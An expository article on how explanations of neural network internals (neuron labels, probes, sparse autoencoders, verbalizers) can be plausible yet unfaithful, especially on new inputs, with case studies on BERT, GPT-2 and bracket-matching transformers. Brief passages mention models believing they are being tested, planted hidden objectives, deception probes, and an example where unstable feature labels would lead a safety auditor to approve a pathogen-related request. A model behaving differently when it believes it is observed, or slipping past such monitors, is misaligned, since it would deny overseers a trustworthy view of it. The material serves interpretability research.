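# When explanations of neural network internals fail: new inputs and claims that humans cannot check

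## What an explanation of a network's internals claims and how it is checked

Interpretability is AI research into what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations using constants, called weights, that are set by training. Developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, and a person can learn almost nothing about it by reading millions of weights. Researchers therefore produce explanations, which are statements, labels or simplified models of what some part of a network represents or computes. Examples include "this neuron detects French" and "the model believes it is being tested".

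Explanations of a model's internals matter for predicting how it will act in untested situations and for finding out whether it conceals something, because its answers to a fixed set of test questions settle neither. But a wrong explanation can look just like a right one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, cites several convincing explanations that later turned out to be false and criticizes the field for regularly mistaking hypotheses for conclusions.

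### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, an activation has 768 numbers.

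Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. It also contains a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. A neuron computes a single number, and when that number is high researchers say that the neuron fires. Heads and MLPs add their output to the activation instead of overwriting it. With $h_\ell$ for the activation after layer $\ell$:

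$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the activation at any depth as the token's starting list plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Because the activation is a sum, it makes sense to ask what one part contributed to it.

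Many neurons do not stand for a single thing, and the same neuron may fire on inputs that look unrelated to a human. Much research has therefore moved from neurons to features, which are usually directions in the space of activations, meaning particular weighted combinations of neurons' activations.

### Labels, probes, proxies and descriptions

The simplest explanation is a label for a neuron or feature. A researcher collects the passages on which it fires most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Language models can also do this, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a system that does it for millions of features. But a short label can be read in more than one way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) distinguishes two readings of "this neuron represents X". The first is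 that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to X and on no others. The second is that the neuron is part of the causal chain through which X affects what the network does. A neuron can meet either condition without meeting the other.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples to read one property (true or false, honest or deceptive) off a network's activations. The researcher chooses the property in advance. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that researchers treat probes only as a source of hypotheses.

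A simplified proxy is a copy of the network with some part replaced by something simpler and more readable. The best-known replacement is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a learned dictionary that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, which are then labeled. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that most interpretations of large models describe such a proxy, and that the labels therefore deserve only as much trust as the match between the proxy and the original network.

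The newest kind of explanation is a description in words. A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and produces a description of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built verbalizers for several of Anthropic's Claude models. One paragraph from a verbalizer may contain half a dozen separate claims. Some are about the model's input text, and others attribute a suspicion or plan to the model.

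### Plausibility and faithfulness

With all these explanations, people can confuse plausibility with faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, if someone trains a text generator on human-written explanations and attaches it to a classifier, its output will sound like human reasons whatever the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think that when legal consequences depend on an explanation, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

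Neuron labels also have this weakness. People are good at finding themes, and Sharkey and colleagues note that even when a direction in activation space is arbitrary, the passages that activate it most strongly often suggest a sensible label. Several popular methods also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Researchers can't directly measure whether an explanation is faithful, because they can inspect every number in the network but the numbers don't come with an interpretation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use indirect tests instead, each with its own assumptions, and the results can differ from one task or model to the next.

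### Four checks

The easiest way to test a neuron's label is to use it to predict where the neuron will fire in text that wasn't used to write the label, then count how often the predictions are right. A person or a language model can make the predictions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a label for each neuron and then to predict, from the label alone, how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. The score measured how closely the predictions tracked the real values. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or roughly one in 300, got a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation.

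An intervention tests an explanation by changing an activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Researchers can replace the activation with one from another run (patching), delete it (ablation), or add a direction to it (steering). In a standard example from Sharkey and colleagues, researchers copy an activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that activation carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

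Testing an explanation by intervention requires full access to the network, and the explanation must be specific enough to predict a particular change in output. Interventions can test whether a part of the network is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A part is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything else is replaced with reference values. Barez and colleagues report that a compact part rarely passes both tests and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. Patching may also insert an activation that no real input would produce.

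Reconstruction asks whether someone who had only the explanation could rebuild the activation. It needs a second model to do the rebuilding. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

If guessing the mean leaves an error of 10 and the reconstruction leaves 3, the FVE is 0.7. A high value shows that the explanation carried a lot of information about the activation, but it doesn't show that the explanation's sentences are true.

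The best way to check an explanation is to compare it with ground truth, a correct answer that researchers know independently of the explanation. Sometimes the answer is in the input. For example, if a verbalizer's output mentions a certain king, anyone can check whether the king is in the text. Researchers can also build the answer in, either by compiling a simple program into a network's weights, so that they know the algorithm exactly, or by deliberately training a secret or a habit into a model (a planted trait) and seeing whether an investigator finds it. However, people mostly want explanations in cases where they have no ground truth.

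More than one explanation can pass the same check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Such networks are about the easiest target one could choose, and these were small enough to list their sub-networks and run strict causal tests on each one. Many different sub-networks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and any given one had several valid interpretations.

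### An invented example: French or accented letters

Suppose a researcher has 100 French sentences, each with at least one accented letter, and 900 English sentences with none. One neuron fires on exactly the French sentences.

A neuron fires on 100 of 1,000 sentences, and those 100 are the only ones in French and the only ones with accented letters. The labels "French" and "accented letters" therefore both predict its firing perfectly. Another 10,000 sentences from the same source would leave both labels at 100%. Switching the neuron off while the network processes these sentences would not show which label is right either, because any drop in performance would occur on text that is both French and accented.

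The researcher now adds 100 Spanish sentences, all with accents. The neuron should fire on none of them if it detects French, and on all 100 if it detects accented letters. If it fires on all 100, the accuracy of the "French" label falls from 100% on the first batch to 0% on the new one. Pooling the two batches would hide this failure, because the label would still be right on 1,000 of 1,100 sentences, or 91%. If the neuron fires on only 37 of the Spanish sentences, both labels are wrong, and perhaps it responds to the letter é.

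*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with more at stake. In its toy training data for a translation model, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el". The neuron is evidence of gender bias if it is read as "doctor", but harmless if it is read as "male". The training data favour neither reading, so an accusation of bias would rest on sentences that the data do not contain.

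### New inputs and claims without an answer key

In general, a test on data from some distribution D supports claims about inputs of the same kind, which are called in-distribution. By itself, it does not support claims about other kinds of input, which are called out-of-distribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this point in statistical terms, noting that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

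D can be narrower than it looks. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general web text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. Even replacing a word with a synonym can change which features are most active. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing a sentence, and scored the overlap as shared features divided by all features in either set. For an SAE on GPT-2, the average overlap across layers was 0.37 after a change of one word and 0.13 after a full rephrasing. For one on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it was 0.78 and 0.54. In their example, the top features change from the cultivation of pathogens to workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on the labels would approve the request. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2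 changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

Other claims cannot be checked directly on any data, familiar or not. No record exists of what a model believes, so nobody can look up whether it "believes it is being tested". Such a claim can only be supported through its consequences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and test whether signs of the belief appear more often on inputs that ought to arouse suspicion. That is evidence for the claim, though other explanations may have the same consequences. Such claims are also hard to refute. If a verbalizer describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, the description is false of the text, but it is less clear whether the computation involved something to do with dogs. For that reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, avoids calling such descriptions false.

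Nine cases from the research literature fall into the resulting grid like this:

| | Researchers can check the claim | Researchers can check only its consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs like those tested** | Audits of models with a planted objective | Natural language autoencoders; measurements of whether Claude believes it is being tested |
| **New inputs or internal states** | Neuron descriptions on a second dataset; transformers that learned to match brackets; interventions that create states the network never reaches in use; deception probes on new kinds of deception | Activation oracles; explanations of knowledge that no supervisor has |

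The cells mark where each case is hardest, and a few cases are near a border. Deception probes are on the left because researchers can stage the lies and so know the answers, although they don't have those answers when they probe a model in everyday use. Activation oracles are models that answer questions about activations. They are trained on questions whose answers researchers already have, which keeps their training data narrow, but they are meant for questions whose answers nobody has. The audits are in the easiest cell by design, since the researchers planted the hidden objective themselves. An objective that arose on its own would belong in the opposite corner.

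## Neuron descriptions that hold on one dataset and fail on another

Real networks also contain neurons whose label depends on which text a researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found many of them in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used the common method of running a large set of sentences through the network, sorting them by how strongly they activate one neuron, and looking for a theme in the top ten.

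The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three datasets. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant, so "song titles" seemed a fair label. When the same network, unchanged, was run on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with a date and reported events such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a third dataset, taken from online novels, characters pulled things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Anyone who had seen only one of the datasets would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

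### The BERT experiment

To find out how common this was, the team used four datasets with 624,712 sentences in all. BERT puts a special token at the start of each sentence, and that token's activation after the last layer serves as a summary of the sentence. The paper calls each of the 768 numbers in this summary a neuron, so its neurons are in the residual stream, not inside an MLP.

Annotators then read sets of ten sentences and looked for a property that at least three sentences in a set shared. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, others were the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of all 768 numbers), and the rest were picked at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not how the team had chosen the sentences.

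| Set of ten sentences | Number annotated | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Although these samples are small, the gap between 14% and 80% is too wide to be due to chance. Top-ten lists do have themes, but random directions have them just as often as neurons, so a list with a theme is no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. The themes also changed between datasets. The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

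Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. A simple linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using only its activation. The sentence farthest along a given direction is therefore one kind of text among Quora questions and another in novels, and the two may have nothing in common.

That explains why the themes differ, but not why they appear at all. The paper attributes them to clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the outer edge of a dataset tend to be close to one another, and annotators notice their shared topic. The same few outliers can also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric did so for 56 of the 768 neurons. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, since it persisted after the team dropped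 the most distant 10% of the Quora sentences.

The third cause is the annotators. One of them found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Some directions did keep a meaning across all four datasets. The team took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Within a single dataset, this held for 23 to 30% of all pairs of neuron and token. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9%, but chance would produce about 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four. The tokens with the most consistent patterns were mostly words like "can", "is" and "that", not topics like "song titles".

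These findings cover only one small model from 2018 and one way of summarizing a sentence. The paper's advice to test an interpretation on several datasets applies more widely, but it became harder to follow by hand once researchers wanted to label every neuron in a network.

### Labels that a language model writes and scores

In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole job for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote each label from passages on which the neuron fired strongly, along with the neuron's value at each token. The score is the correlation between the values $s_t$ that GPT-4 then guessed from the label alone and the real values $a_t$:

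$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it.

Everything then depends on the passages. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues, the score came from ten passages of GPT-2 XL's training corpus: five that activated the neuron most strongly and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues show with an example how much this can miss. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". On the five strongest passages, which contain "2000", the label does fine. The error comes to light only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random passages. If a share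 $p$ of the corpus contains it, the probability of that is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If "2001" appears in one in every 1,000 passages, the test would detect the mistake about once in 200 tries. The rest of the time, the label could score a perfect 1 even though half of what it covers is wrong.

Newer labelling systems are better at describing neurons with several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates the meanings, revises each description using feedback from the neuron's activations, and reaches higher correlations than single-pass methods on three open models. But a higher correlation is still no evidence that a description holds for words missing from the scoring passages.

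### Testing the labels for errors and causal effect

Huang and colleagues looked for the errors directly in a sample of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, drawn from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%). To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, then had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

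The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their labels (the precision), and the labels fit 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored 0. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Within this select group, the original score was almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1).

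Huang and colleagues made the test strict by counting any activation above zero as firing, so a neuron that responds strongly to its theme and faintly to many other things would do badly. Whether faint responses matter became a central question in the later dispute over neurons.

They also tested whether the neurons do what their labels suggest. If a neuron represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then swapping in its value from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They never found a task where swapping one neuron was enough, so they swapped groups. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, they ranked neurons by how confidently the labels tied them to the concept and swapped the top few percent, then progressively more.

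On most tasks, neurons picked by label had about as much effect as neurons picked at random. The exception was numbers, where picking by label gave a modest advantage. Picking neurons that fired on the relevant words in the test prompts, and not on the other words, worked far better. This method had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, but its success shows that groups of neurons with the right effect existed, and picking by label had mostly missed them.

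The descriptions may fail partly because English is imprecise. Over 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", but "related to pizza", for example, has no exact meaning. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in something more exact, like a programming language.

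### Labels for networks that learned nothing

The random directions in BERT were a control, and the annotators found themes in them even though nobody had reason to expect a concept there. A stricter control is to randomize the entire network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many small regions that some were bound to match by chance, and it did not correct for this.

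The paper gives a similar demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looked for internal directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, and a probe could also predict the sentiment to some extent. SAEs can have the same problem. The paper cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found seemingly interpretable SAE features in untrained transformers.

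A network with random weights still turns different words into different numbers, so its activations preserve much of the structure of the text. A feature that responds to the word "goal" will get a label about football. That label may describe the text correctly, but it is not evidence that the network learned anything about football.

In the BERT example, correcting for the number of comparisons is enough to remove the false correlations. In harder cases, the effect is clearly larger than chance but no larger than in a network with random weights. The authors therefore recommend running every method on both the trained network and a copy with random weights, and trusting only the difference. When they did this for probes, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. Researchers can also randomize a single block or compare with a partly trained copy to get a better idea of where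 a finding comes from.

Comparison with a random copy can't decide between two labels that both beat it. *Dead Salmons* describes two causes of this kind of ambiguity. With labels and probes, the data are usually too poor to rule out the alternatives, as with French and accented letters, and admitting only simple explanations helps. With interventions, the cause is that a network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. If a researcher switches one off and another takes over, the output doesn't change, and the first mechanism looks idle when it wasn't. More targeted interventions can help there. *Dead Salmons* considers this kind of ambiguity a deeper problem than the dead salmon itself, because no statistical correction removes it.

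### The case that neurons are readable after all

By 2026 many researchers had switched from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mainly because neurons tend to respond to things that seem unrelated, which is called polysemanticity. The leading explanation for it was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who worked on the OpenAI labelling system, publicly changed his mind. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its best evidence. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. His more recent figures count "poles", where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about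 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4%. The 2023 project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

He thinks much of the remaining mess comes from neurons that branch out during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If many neurons are like this, conflicting labels from different datasets may just describe different branches of the same neuron's development. That would make the BERT result less worrying for anyone who wants to understand how networks learn, but someone with a single label from a single dataset still wouldn't know what else will make the neuron fire.

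Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the 90% figure. That figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single thing.

The technical follow-up came on November 10. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model from the same family, at Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata also works. They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents investigate neurons and write descriptions, and tested these in three ways:

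- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the team switched a neuron off and put simulated values in its place, in the range where it fires strongly, they recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover.
- From the descriptions, a model could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

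These results are much better than those for GPT-2 XL, but the tests differ. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, because they find that neurons have most of their influence there. Huang and colleagues count every activation above zero. If weak activations have little influence, the 2023 labels failed partly on cases that barely affect the model's output. But a 2.9% rise in loss is an average, and a rare behaviour that depended on weak activations could break completely without changing that average much.

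Other recent work also favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, respond to the complaint that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. They look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. This is clever because an MLP neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream on every dataset, scaled by its activation.

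One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, pushes the output toward "John" when the model is asked about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers still need data to learn when a neuron will fire, which is often the main question in safety monitoring. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

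The BERT illusion and the Goodfire results can both be right, because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at coordinates of the residual stream, while Goodfire looked at units inside the MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a theoretical reason to expect the two to differ. She thinks the residual stream has more need to represent extra features, and that doing so throughout the network would create too much interference.

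### The objections and the choice of inputs

The essay got a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the 2023 tests on GPT-2 XL, called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings is understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed much overall. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

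Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still have little idea how the neurons together produce a plan or a proof. Cammarata concedes that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, raises the objection closest to the BERT result. The writer praises Goodfire's work but asks which prompts and documents it rests on, and worries that a method can look excellent on familiar text without helping anyone predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The writer suggests trying patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave oddly, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts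 designed to get around a model's safety training. The writer also proposes judging an explanation by whether it tells you more than reading the prompt would.

The published tests only partly show whether a description will hold on other datasets. The abstract by Tigges and colleagues gives the size of the corpus but not its make-up. Comparison with random text is also a weak test. Random English passages, for instance, would not show whether a neuron responds to French or to accented letters. The test with newly written text is better because it does not depend on the corpus. Still, it shows only that text matching the description makes the neuron fire. It does not show what else does, which is where the GPT-2 XL labels did worst. The appendix by Tigges and colleagues describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Someone who studied that neuron on a collection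 of storm reports might well never connect it with Colorado.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a second LessWrong group, inneratom-ai (2026), checked how far the sparsity result extends. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits Goodfire's optimism. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, no person could read that many labels to understand why the model chose one word.

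The same post questions how much of the neurons' apparent selectivity comes from the way Goodfire's model sorts its inputs. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert's neurons therefore receive a preselected slice of text, and on that slice they look unusually selective. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the router depends much less on what the token is, nor has it run its planned test of the 90% figure.

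## Transformers trained on brackets: predicting what a network does on new inputs

With strings of brackets, researchers can change one property at a time. Text datasets differ in many ways at once, so when a neuron's label fails on a new dataset, it is hard for researchers to tell which difference caused the failure.

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a later partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. For example, `([{}])` is balanced, but `([)]` is not. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses the example `([{}])`, where the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Researchers write Dyck-(k, m) for the set of balanced strings with k types of bracket and a depth of at most m.

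One way to check whether a string's brackets balance is to delete every adjacent matching pair and repeat. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) shows this on `(())(()())`, which shrinks to `()()` after one round and to nothing after two. Each level of nesting takes one round. Suppose one network has learned to do two rounds of deletion and another keeps track of the depth. No test on strings up to depth two can tell them apart, but the first fails at depth three.

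This problem resembles the one with French and accented letters, but here researchers always know the correct answer and can generate as many deeper, longer or differently arranged strings as they like. They also know the correct value of internal quantities such as depth, so they can check an explanation of the network's internals as well as its output. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, calls for tests of this kind, where explanations must predict behaviour on new data for which the supposed mechanism still works but the shortcuts no longer do.

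### A simplified copy that fails on new strings

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict the next bracket in a string. Each network trained on 200,000 strings, which had 20 bracket types nested at most 10 deep. The team scored predictions only for closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket.

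In 2021, Yao and colleagues had already worked out by hand how such a transformer could do the task. The first attention head attends equally to all positions and averages their values, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. After $t$ brackets, this average is the depth divided by $t$, and the MLP turns it into a code for the depth. The second head then finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After `([]`, for example, the depth is 1 and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is `(`, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be `)`.

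To see whether the trained networks did something similar, Friedman and colleagues examined the second head. An attention head computes a query and a key at every position, each of them a list of numbers (32 in these networks). It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with each key so far, and the larger the product, the more information it copies from that position. Nobody can picture 32 dimensions, so researchers usually simplify. The team tried three ways of doing so:

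- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the keys and queries vary most. The team kept the first few and dropped the rest.
- Clustering replaces each key and each query with the center of the nearest cluster.
- One-hot attention leaves the keys and queries alone but puts all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring position.

The team fitted the first two simplifications to 1,000 training strings, while the third needs no data. Plots of the simplified keys and queries looked a lot like Yao's method, with depth laid out neatly along the main directions. Many interpretability researchers would have stopped at these plots, but the team also ran each simplification as a working copy of the network (a simplified proxy) on new strings. They measured how far the proxy's attention pattern diverged from the original's, and how often the two predicted the same bracket.

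| Test strings | Original network | Copy with simplified keys and queries | Copy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket structures from training, with different bracket types | Perfect | Nearly 100% agreement, even with four dimensions | Faithful |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Often disagrees with the original | Faithful |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% correct | Fails in cases the original gets right, such as depths 11 and 12 | Slightly better than the original |

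A structure here is the pattern of opening and closing brackets with their types ignored.

Someone who studied the SVD copy would think that the network generalizes worse than it does, and someone who studied the one-hot copy would think that it generalizes better than it does. The one-hot copy does better because, on deep strings, the original often gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads too much over other positions. One-hot attention puts all the attention on whichever position had the most. Because the direction of the error depends on the simplification, a researcher can't correct for it by adding a safety margin.

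The second row of the table tests strings much like those the training source normally produces. Fifteen pairs of brackets have about 9.7 million possible structures, so almost every fresh string from that source has a structure the network has never seen. Friedman and colleagues report that their results on such fresh strings were nearly identical to those on long strings with new structures. The copies passed only the more unusual test, on strings with familiar structures, which were all short. A researcher could therefore have been misled here without any change in where the data came from. The test on deeper nesting does involve a true shift in the data.

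### Directions that barely vary in the fitting data

SVD keeps the directions that vary most in the data it is fitted to. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with variances of 99 and 1 on the fitting data. Dropping the second number gives an FVE of 0.99. If both numbers have a variance of 50 on new data, the same simplification has an FVE of 0.5.

In the bracket networks, one of the leading directions showed whether the depth was odd or even, which helps match brackets because the number of positions between a bracket and its partner is always even. When a simplified copy attended to the wrong position, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one, so the copies still distinguished odd depths from even ones but were less precise about the exact depth. At depths beyond 10, the original network's keys and queries lay roughly where one would expect based on the shallower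 ones, but closer together. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the network also separates the deeper levels along further directions, which the SVD had dropped because shallow strings barely use them. They didn't confirm this, and because they hadn't reverse-engineered the first layer, they couldn't predict precisely where the deeper levels should lie.

Refitting the SVD on deeper strings might fix that problem, but it would help less with directions that matter a lot yet vary little even on familiar data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned two yes-or-no features of its input perfectly, one easy and one hard. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the main directions shows clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of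 the hard one, although the network uses both in the same way. This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard one first narrowed the difference. The experiment comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which Friedman and colleagues cite as a possible explanation of their own result.

They also repeated their test on a more practical task, training four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions and then simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified model and the original agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head seemed to copy such names by finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeating what came next. When this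 head was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated names was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for an unseen language.

Some shifts did no damage. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code also helps predict which bracket comes next. A new verb also made no visible difference in a task where networks translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Other researchers had found that networks that handle the new verb well represent it close to the verbs they were trained on, so it needs no new directions. This fits the proposed mechanism and suggests that the damage depends on whether new inputs use directions that the simplification discarded.

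These networks are tiny by current standards, and the team simplified only one component at a time. Explaining a larger circuit means simplifying many components at once, which could make the errors bigger.

### The same mechanism in sparse autoencoders

SAEs also learn their directions from a particular dataset. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of dropped directions into a theory. The theory also covers transcoders, which are similar dictionaries that reconstruct an MLP's output from its input.

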